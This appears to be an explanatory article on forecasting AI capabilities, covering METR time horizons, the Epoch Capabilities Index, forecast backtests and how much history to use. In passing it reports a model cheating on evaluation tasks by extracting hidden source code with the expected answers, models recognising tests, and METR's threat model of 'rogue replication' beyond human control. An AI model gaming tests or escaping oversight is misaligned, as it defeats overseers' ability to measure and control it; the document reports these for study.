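# Short-Term and Long-Term Forecasts of AI Systems: Recent Data, Historical Trends and the Choice of Periods

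## What is forecast, how far ahead, and from which records

AI forecasting uses records of past systems to estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a later date and how they will tend to behave. Developers rely on these estimates to decide which safeguards a coming model needs, and governments need them to time their rules. Many AI forecasts fit a line to past results and extend it, a basic technique that is older than AI. Intel cofounder Gordon Moore saw the density of components on a chip doubling at a regular pace and predicted that it would keep doubling. According to The Indian Express in April 2026, his observation held up for more than 50 years. The hard part is deciding how much of the record to use, which depends on what is being forecast and how far ahead.

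### Capability and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how often it does something in given conditions. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never write one.

Capability and propensity can change separately from one model to the next. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model's capabilities as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tried (fixed sets of tasks with a score). For Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, Anthropic reported a low propensity for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping a user with misuse, at about the level of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Capability rose while propensity stayed roughly flat, so a forecast of propensity based on capability would have been wrong. Both results are Anthropic's own measurements, and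 the propensity result came from an automated test, which some models can recognise as a test.

### Three spans

The lead time of a forecast is how far ahead it looks. It matters because different things can change over different lead times.

Over weeks to months, people mostly keep using the same model. Its training is finished, but the instructions and tools that users give it, its safeguards, and access to it can still change. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the launch and later restored it, and no trend in benchmark scores would have helped anyone predict that.

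A forecast of up to about a year covers the next one or two models. These are not finished, but they will probably resemble the current ones, and their developer may already be training them. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, considered this period when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the evaluation was meant to judge how far "a new model, or near-future models" posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

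A forecast several years ahead is about systems that nobody has designed yet. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) extended METR's trend to estimate when AI systems could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). The estimate was between mid-2028 and mid-2031, though the paper noted that the trend might change before then.

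### Records, logarithmic scales and doubling times

A time series of AI progress is a list of dates with a measured value beside each. The dates are usually the release dates of models, so they are unevenly spaced. Forecasters often keep only the frontier, meaning the best result any model had achieved by each date.

Some records are percentages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents (models that work through many steps with tools) raised their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Because a percentage like this can't exceed 100%, the rate can double only once more, to 92%. For long trends, forecasters want a quantity that can keep growing.

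METR's task time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled humans need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues put it at 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025), which is 3,300 times as long. On a linear scale with o3 plotted 10 centimetres above zero, GPT-2 would be 0.03 millimetres above zero. A logarithmic scale makes both values readable by giving equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1 minute to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 1 hour to 2. Growth by a constant factor then appears as a straight line, and any bend in the line is a change in the growth rate.

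The steepness of that line is the slope, the rate of progress per unit of time. The doubling time expresses the same thing in days or months. A quantity that starts at y₀ and doubles every d days has, after t days, the value

y = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

and its base-2 logarithm is log₂ y₀ + t/d, which is a straight line that climbs by 1/d doublings a day. Over a year the quantity multiplies by 2^(365/d). To go the other way, from a yearly factor g to a doubling time, divide 365 by log₂ g.

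| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 207 days | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 150 days | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 120 days | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 16.6 |

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. This is equivalent to growth by a factor of 3.4 a year, with a range from 2.9 to 4.6. Yearly factors make differences in growth easier to see, since a drop in doubling time from 120 days to 90 looks modest but doubles the yearly factor. METR's estimates also depend on which years are included in the fit. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, restates them as growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since.

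A doubling time works backwards too. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with one of the METR paper's co-authors, Rein started from a horizon of about two hours in late September 2025 and halved it every seven months. Exact steps give one hour in February 2025, half an hour in July 2024 and a quarter of an hour in December 2023. (Rein, doing it aloud, landed a few months earlier.)

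### How METR derives a task time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. The original suite had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program could score each one. The shortest take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a financial simulation tool run 30 times faster. As models improved, METR needed longer tasks, and its Time Horizon 1.1 release (METR, 2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on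 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Next, METR times people on the tasks. For the original paper, professionals with an average of about five years of experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers had no timings for 21 tasks and used their own estimates. The people came to each task without background knowledge of the project, so METR advises reading a "two-hour task" as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

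Then the models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. Models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. METR summarises the decline for each model with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 100% and 0%:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.86, using natural logarithms, the curve passes through 80% at 24 minutes, 50% at two hours and 20% at ten hours, so the model's 80% time horizon is 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in real models, with 80% horizons four to six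 times shorter than 50% horizons, while the two horizons doubled at almost the same pace (204 and 207 days).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours. An AI agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate applies to tasks of that length as a group, and success on individual tasks varies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon of any single model is also a rough estimate. In a note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) puts the error historically at about a factor of two in each direction.

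### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks

METR built a single scale covering a wide range of difficulty from new tasks, while Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, builds one from existing tests. Each of these benchmarks covers only a narrow range of difficulty. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models would all score near the top on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining benchmarks into one scale. Epoch publishes the continuing results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score and includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

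The method assumes that one number C describes the capability of a model, and that a benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

with the same S-shaped function as before. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. The steepness governs how fast scores change around that point. Epoch's example is a pair of benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, with the same difficulty of 145.4. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on the steeper ARC-AGI.

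C, D and α are all unknown beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. A model's estimated capability depends on the difficulty of its benchmarks, and a benchmark's estimated difficulty depends on the capability of the models tested on it. This would be circular if each model were tested on only one benchmark, but models tested on several link the benchmarks to each other. For example, if models X and Y have both been tested on an easy benchmark, and Y and Z on a hard one, Y's scores make it possible to compare X and Z even though they share no benchmark. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end carry little information.

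The index's units are arbitrary, and only differences between values are meaningful. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch thinks ten points should in theory be an equal step anywhere on the scale, but *General capability*, an essay that likens the index to IQ, objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps.

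The fit does not use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 of their units a year, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A straight line on this scale corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, which is why charts of the ECI need no logarithmic axis. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began, so a rise of ten points in a year would correspond to a doubling time of six months. Ho and colleagues make a similar conversion for their own units, in which a rise of 0.55 in a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. That is a doubling time of a little over four months, though their main text says around five.

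### Eight points

An invented series shows the problem that all these records pose. Someone measures the frontier time horizon every six months:

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 48 | 144 | 432 |

The first five values double at each step, which is a factor of 4 a year. Each of the last three is triple the value before it, which is a factor of 9 a year, or a doubling time of about 115 days. A persistence forecast keeps the latest value, 432 minutes (7.2 hours), for future dates. A trend extrapolation continues the past growth, so the forecaster must choose an estimation window, the stretch of past data used to calculate the slope.

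| Lead time | No change | Growth as in the first five points | Growth as in the last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.2 hours | 8.1 hours | 8.6 hours |
| 1 year | 7.2 hours | 29 hours | 65 hours |
| 3 years | 7.2 hours | 461 hours | 5,249 hours |

One month ahead, the two growth rates give forecasts that differ by 7%, which is less than the error in measuring the horizon. Three years ahead, the forecasts differ by a factor of 11, with one giving a project of under three months of working time and the other a project of more than two and a half years. A line through all eight points gives a yearly growth factor of about 5.6, which matches neither rate. Whether the change in growth rate looks sudden also depends on how the points are grouped. Averaging them in pairs gives four yearly values of 1.5, 6, 32 and 288, which grow by factors of 4, 5.3 and 9, so the change looks gradual.

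The last three points may mark a break, the date of a lasting change in slope. They may also reflect a run of unusually good models or a change in the test. Three points are little evidence for choosing between these explanations, but they are the only ones that show the current pace.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on a November 2026 METR investigation that used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anyone forecasting those models has to decide how much of that faster pace to carry forward, and the choice may differ between a forecast for the spring of 2027 and one for 2030.

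## Forecasting weeks to a year ahead

Persistence, which keeps the latest value, and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent growth, are hard to beat over short lead times. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, teaches both in his forecasting course, where he calls them zeroth-order and first-order approximation. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of his lecture notes, covers when each works and when each fails.

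### When persistence wins and when the trend does

Steinhardt illustrates persistence with homework. Students who think through an assignment problem by problem tend to expect it to go faster than it does, and they would do better to average the time their last three to five assignments took. The same method works for some public statistics. The United States deported 332,227 people in 2016 and 337,287 in 2018, a difference of 1.5% despite a change of president. Persistence works badly for border arrests, which have often changed sharply from one year to the next. Past volatility is therefore a good guide to whether persistence is reliable.

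Covid is his example of persistence failing. Confirmed cases in the United Kingdom were stable until 23 February 2020 and then began to rise. Most people expected cases to grow but still assumed the world at the end of March would look much as it had in mid-February. Extending the case numbers would have warned them, though the result depended on the method. A straight line through the figures for 15 to 25 February adds only about 0.002 cases per million people each day. A straight line through the logarithm of the figures, which assumes exponential growth, fits worse up to late February but much better from then until mid-March, and predicts far more cases.

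The choice of quantity to extend also mattered. Extending the late-February trend in free intensive-care beds would have predicted almost no change, because the cases that would fill those beds had not happened yet.

Trend extrapolation fails when growth runs into a limit. Early in 2020, COVID-19 cases were doubling about every 4.5 days, and at that rate everyone in the world would have caught the virus within four months. Steinhardt also gives the example of the computing power used in the largest AI experiments, which grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. When he updated the lecture in 2022, the record had risen from 1.35 × 10²⁴ operations to 2.53 × 10²⁴ in roughly a year, so extending the old rate would have given a forecast that was too high by a factor of five.

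METR's task time horizon is a good measure for comparing the methods. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. By then, METR had published two growth rates, a doubling every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently. The table shows the best scores each rate predicts for three and a half months later, alongside the actual best scores among models released by late November. All the figures come from METR's original set of tasks.

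| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2 h 17 min | 26 min |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3 h 14 min | 37 min |
| Doubling every 4 months | 4 h 11 min | 48 min |
| Best score | 4 h 49 min | 30 min |

The faster trend came closest for the 50% horizon and persistence came closest for the 80% horizon, over the same months and on the same tasks. The 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was for Claude Opus 4.5, and the 80% horizon of 30 minutes was for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five* noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, so its advantage was mainly on longer tasks. One comparison can't show which method is better, especially when the measurements are this uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, quoted in the forum post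 *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

A rough way to decide whether to forecast no change (persistence) is to compare the growth expected over the lead time with the measurement error. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by 19% in a month, well within METR's typical error of a factor of two. In a year it grows by a factor of eight, and persistence is indefensible unless something has stopped progress. Persistence fails sooner than the factor of two suggests, because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and affects all models in a similar way, so METR can measure the gap between two models more precisely than either model's score.

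For a growing quantity, the latest value is also a better starting point than Steinhardt's average of the last few. If the last five record scores span eight months, their average reflects the frontier of about four months ago, which at this pace was half as high as today's.

### What is already settled

Much of what will happen in the next few months is already under way, and some people know about it. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, about two weeks before the public release. METR could then measure what outsiders still had to forecast, and OpenAI could do so even earlier. A developer's best internal model may be months ahead of anything on a public chart. An outsider forecasting what exists inside a company should add that gap to the lead time.

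Chip orders also help forecasters judge whether a sudden jump in computing power is possible. Chips must be ordered, delivered and installed before a large training run, so most of the computing power for next year's models is already installed or on order. Orders are less useful for predicting how good the models will be, since that also depends on algorithms and training methods. A sudden jump in computing power would invalidate METR's short forecasts, and METR asked OpenAI about it. OpenAI replied that the capabilities METR had measured were in line with the growth in OpenAI's training compute.

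Release schedules matter because the best public score stays the same until a developer releases a better model, and then may jump by several months' worth of growth in a day. In a month without such a release, a forecast of no change is exactly right. New scores also take time to appear, because a time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR added Opus 4.5, a November release, to its chart on 19 December. Some models wait longer or never appear. In early September 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. A forecast of "the highest score on METR's chart at the end of the year" therefore depends partly on what METR will have time to measure.

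The test may also change. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. At a four-month doubling time, this 55% increase equals two and a half months of progress.

### How METR bounded the next six months

METR has used short extrapolations to judge whether models that do not exist yet could be dangerous. It considered two threats: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets hold of computers and money and keeps itself running without human control. Since either could happen inside a company before a release, METR wanted an upper limit on what the developer might build in the following months.

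In its assessment of GPT-5, METR concluded that "further incremental development" was unlikely to create these risks. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important changes in how the model worked or what it had access to. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, so another increase of the same proportion would give about 3 hours 20 minutes.

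This kind of limit isn't tied to a date. It covers the next model only if that model turns out to be a small improvement, which is what we need a forecast to predict. METR later acknowledged the circularity and said it would define future assessments by inputs, such as calendar time or computing power. OpenAI also roughly reached the limit within four months. On the larger set of tasks, the same calculation gives a limit of 6 hours 18 minutes, and METR's estimate for GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, was about six and a half hours. The difference is well within the measurement error.

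For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, METR set a limit for the next six months instead. The calculation had three steps:

1. METR resampled its data many times, a technique called bootstrapping. Each resample gave a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. In each resample, METR extended the growth from that horizon, but as if OpenAI had reached it 60 days earlier. This allowed for equally capable models in use inside the company before the release.
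3. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the results, a value that only one resample in 40 exceeded.

In symbols, each resample gives a horizon of

H(t) = h × 2^((t + 60)/d)

where t is the number of days after the release, h is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time. METR's best estimate of h was 2 hours 42 minutes. In mid-April 2026, about 150 days after the release, t + 60 is 210. With a doubling time of seven months the formula gives 5 hours 24 minutes, and with four months about 9 hours. METR's 97.5th percentile for April was 13 hours 25 minutes. To get there from the best estimate, the horizon would have to double every 91 days. Starting from 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of METR's confidence interval, a doubling time of about 175 days would be enough.

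So METR didn't choose between the seven-month and four-month trends. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had landed between them, within the confidence interval of both, so its result didn't settle which was right. By taking a high percentile, METR gave the most weight to fast growth and high starting points. This is sensible because using the slow trend when the fast one held could lead METR to call a dangerous model safe, while the opposite error would lead to some unnecessary testing and safeguards. METR added a margin by asking whether even a 20-hour horizon would be dangerous, since it thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below that.

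It concluded that the risk would be low. Models with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer projects, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. They would also be unreliable on much shorter projects, because the 80% horizon tends to be about a quarter as long. Human review would also limit how much AI could speed up research. If reviewing the AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, the speed-up is less than tenfold. METR had also seen agents solve hour-long coding problems and then make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

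These arguments are reasonable, but the conclusion depended on no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power occurring. It also depended partly on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. METR noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months. Even so, METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists extrapolation among the evidence for the wider assessments of the AI industry that METR plans to make.

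### What later models scored

METR's estimates for OpenAI's next models, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, were both about six and a half hours. That is half the April limit, so neither exceeded it. Both estimates were well below the 9 hours that the four-month trend gives for April, but they were already above the seven-month trend's 5 hours 24 minutes, so METR was right not to rely on the seven-month trend.

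The frontier as a whole moved faster than OpenAI's models. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also released in February, was about 12 hours. The limit was meant only for OpenAI, but the industry as a whole had come close to it after three months and may have reached it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical model in March that cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the cut for Opus 4.6 was that large, its horizon under the method METR used in November would have been about 15 hours.

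By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best agents. In November it had calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The answer was about 10 hours, or a little over 15 without some faulty tasks. The April limit was therefore close to the longest horizon METR could measure with any confidence at the time. The larger set of tasks helped for a few months, but in May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

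When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended mostly on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

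METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well have been correct, but because METR used the trend to interpret a measurement, the result can't count as evidence that the trend held.

### Forecasts made about a year ahead

Steinhardt commissioned one of the earliest public tests of AI forecasting. In August 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money by predicting the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of June 2022. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best models then scored about 7%, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt reported that the forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, while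 the actual best scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The MATH score came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published just before the deadline.

The forecasters were far off on MATH, but extrapolating the trend wouldn't have helped, because the benchmark was only a few months old and had hardly any trend to extend. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have done even worse.

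By early 2025 there was much more data. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores and used one of them to predict scores for January 2026. Their method first fits a straight line through the Elo ratings of the best models against release date. Elo is a rating from head-to-head contests, and here it comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The method then fits an S-shaped curve that converts an Elo rating into a benchmark score:

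Elo = c × date + d, and score = σ(e × Elo + f)

where c, d, e and f come from the data. The advantage of going through Elo is that a rating has no ceiling, so a straight line can continue, while the curve keeps the predicted score below 100%.

They chose the method partly by backtesting, which means fitting a method to older data and checking its predictions against later results. On 38 models, predicting Elo from the date and then the score from Elo had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. Another method, which replaced Elo with a summary of many benchmark scores, had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but fewer of the leading models had the data it needed. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provided little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

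The study made two forecasts for each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) and Cybench (cybersecurity challenges). One forecast was for models in a simple agent with a few basic tools, and the other was for the best published setup. The setup could make a big difference. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple agent and 62.2% in the best setup. The last column shows the scores that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

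| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best setup | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |

The forecast for the best setup was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The misses look more uneven when converted into time. Pimpale and colleagues also gave dates for reaching 90%, March 2026 for SWE-bench Verified and December 2026 for Cybench. An S-shaped curve through those dates and the January forecasts passes 81% on SWE-bench Verified in about October 2025, a month or two before Opus 4.5 reached that score. It passes 82% on Cybench in about July 2026, about eight months after Opus 4.5 did.

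The forecasters had expected that their predictions, if wrong, would be too low. Most of their data came from models that improved through more initial training, but OpenAI's o1 had recently shown that models could also improve by reasoning for longer before answering. They had also noticed that few people had tried hard to get good Cybench scores, so part of the later rise may have come from better agents.

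Pimpale and colleagues also predicted a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, where 1 is the level of a human expert. Their 95% interval for reaching 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that almost any result would have fit it.

A survey that asked people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025 covers almost the same period and allows a comparison with human judgement. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median answer was about right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, which tests how well models use a computer. Cybench was again the exception, with a median 20 points too low.

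### Whether the misses lean one way

Most of the large misses were too low. Besides the Hypermind forecasts and Cybench, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. (Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.)

Simple extrapolations from an old slope have often been too low as well. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had all arrived one to three months ahead of METR's seven-month doubling trend. A more extreme case is the time horizon of models that work without writing out their reasoning first. Researchers extrapolated it from data covering 2019 to April 2026, and their median prediction was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028. In September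 2026, the follow-up post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra had solved nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of the post's wider range, 8 minutes, was above the prediction.

Some forecasts were too high, including Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that some of the group's own forecasters, who expect very fast progress, overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench in the 2025 survey. The possible size of a miss also depends on how high the forecast is. A forecast of 87% can be at most 13 points too low, while one of 12.7% can be 87 points too low. People usually write forecasting questions about new, difficult benchmarks, where scores start near the bottom and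 forecasts have much more room to be too low than too high. Forecasters do tend to underestimate progress, but a list of misses in percentage points exaggerates this tendency.

For benchmarks that run from 0% to 100%, the evidence from 2025 doesn't clearly show whether extrapolating trends would have been more accurate than surveying people. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen survey respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts, and suspected that the forecasts were too low partly because respondents had stressed how hard the benchmark was instead of extending the trend. But Pimpale and colleagues did extend the trend, and their forecast was still 16 points too low, only slightly better than the survey's. The survey was also fairly close on SWE-bench Verified.

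In a newer test, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel forecast progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult competitive-programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the median forecasts as low, and the institute thinks recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the panel disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best model to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030.

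The panel also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the institute ran the survey in the spring, the longest was 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months is a doubling every 6.8 months, almost exactly METR's old long-run trend. The experts may not have calculated a growth rate, but their median implies that the faster growth since 2024 would not continue through the year.

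Extending the four-month doubling time instead would have given a forecast of 6 hours. Extending the 89-day doubling time that METR found in its January update for 50% horizons since 2024 would have given about 10 hours. The question stays open until the end of December, and the answer will depend partly on which tasks METR uses and how it scores cheating. If the best model ends the year near 3 or 4 hours, the panel will have been right to expect slower growth. If it reaches 6 hours or more, the panel will have forecast too low again, and simply extrapolating the recent trend would have avoided the error.

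## How error grows with lead time, and how much history to use

The experts surveyed in spring 2026 gave forecasts that match METR's old seven-month doubling time, although data since 2024 suggest a much shorter one. Forecasters in many fields have had to choose between a long record and a short one, and AI's history alone is too short to show which is better. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the costs of older technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, to measure how quickly forecast errors grow.

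### Backtests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost records and kept the 53 in which costs had clearly fallen. Many of the records have only 15 or 20 yearly values. Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk in the United States, about 40% for transistors, and more than 50% for DNA sequencing.

They then backtested one simple method on all 53. For every possible starting year, they averaged the yearly changes over the previous five years and extended that average to every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. They chose five years, a very short estimation window, because it left many later years to test against.

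The method rests on a model called a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant slope plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever this one ended, so shocks never wear off. The forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average of the last m changes once for each step of the lead time T. If the shocks are independent and each has variance s², the variance of the forecast error is

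s² × (T + T²/m)

The T in the bracket comes from future shocks. Each step adds one independent shock, and the variances add up. This part would remain even if the forecaster knew the true slope. The T²/m comes from the error in the estimated slope. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is s²/m, and the forecast multiplies the slope by T, which multiplies the variance by T². The two parts are equal when the lead time is as long as the window. At longer lead times, the slope error adds more to the variance than the future shocks do.

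The square root of the formula gives the typical size of an error, shown here in multiples of s:

| Lead time | 5 steps of history | 16 steps of history | Slope known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 steps | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 steps | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

More than tripling the history hardly improves a forecast one step ahead, but it cuts the typical error by a third at 20 steps. The forecaster must also estimate s from the same few changes. With only five changes, this doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated s², so error bars must be wider than those calculated from the table.

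The actual errors grew with lead time in roughly the predicted proportions, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond traced this to correlated shocks, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Once they allowed for that, the model matched the errors well. The correlation matters for long forecasts. Using 33 yearly changes, they put the chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, compared with about 1% if the shocks were independent.

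Farmer and Lafond also tried longer windows, and errors kept falling up to 16 steps, the longest window that enough of the records could support. Some records contain obvious breaks, but these were too small or too rare to make old data harmful on average. This is good evidence for using a long history, but Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies by looking at each whole record, including the years that the backtests then forecast. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled was less likely to qualify, which makes trends look more durable than they would to someone choosing in advance. They report, however, that their basic results didn't depend on which series they included. There was also some sign that progress had been slower than forecast at lead times beyond 11 years.

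AI may be harder to forecast than any of these technologies. Those that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest, improved by a factor of 2.3 a year, while METR's time horizon has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year even on its slower trend.

Forecasting cost with Wright's law, which relates it to the total number of units ever produced, doesn't avoid the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this approach with forecasting from time and found that when one forecast was too high or too low, the other nearly always missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

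### Starting from the latest point or from a fitted line

Many forecasters instead fit a straight line to all the points, as Kwa and colleagues did for the time horizon. This assumes that each point's distance from the line is temporary, so the forecast starts from the line rather than from the latest point.

Suppose the trend line puts the horizon at four hours today, the newest model's measured horizon is six hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. The line predicts 32 hours a year from now, while the random walk predicts 48. The random walk's forecast is better if the extra two hours are a real advance that later models will build on, but the line's is better if they are a lucky measurement.

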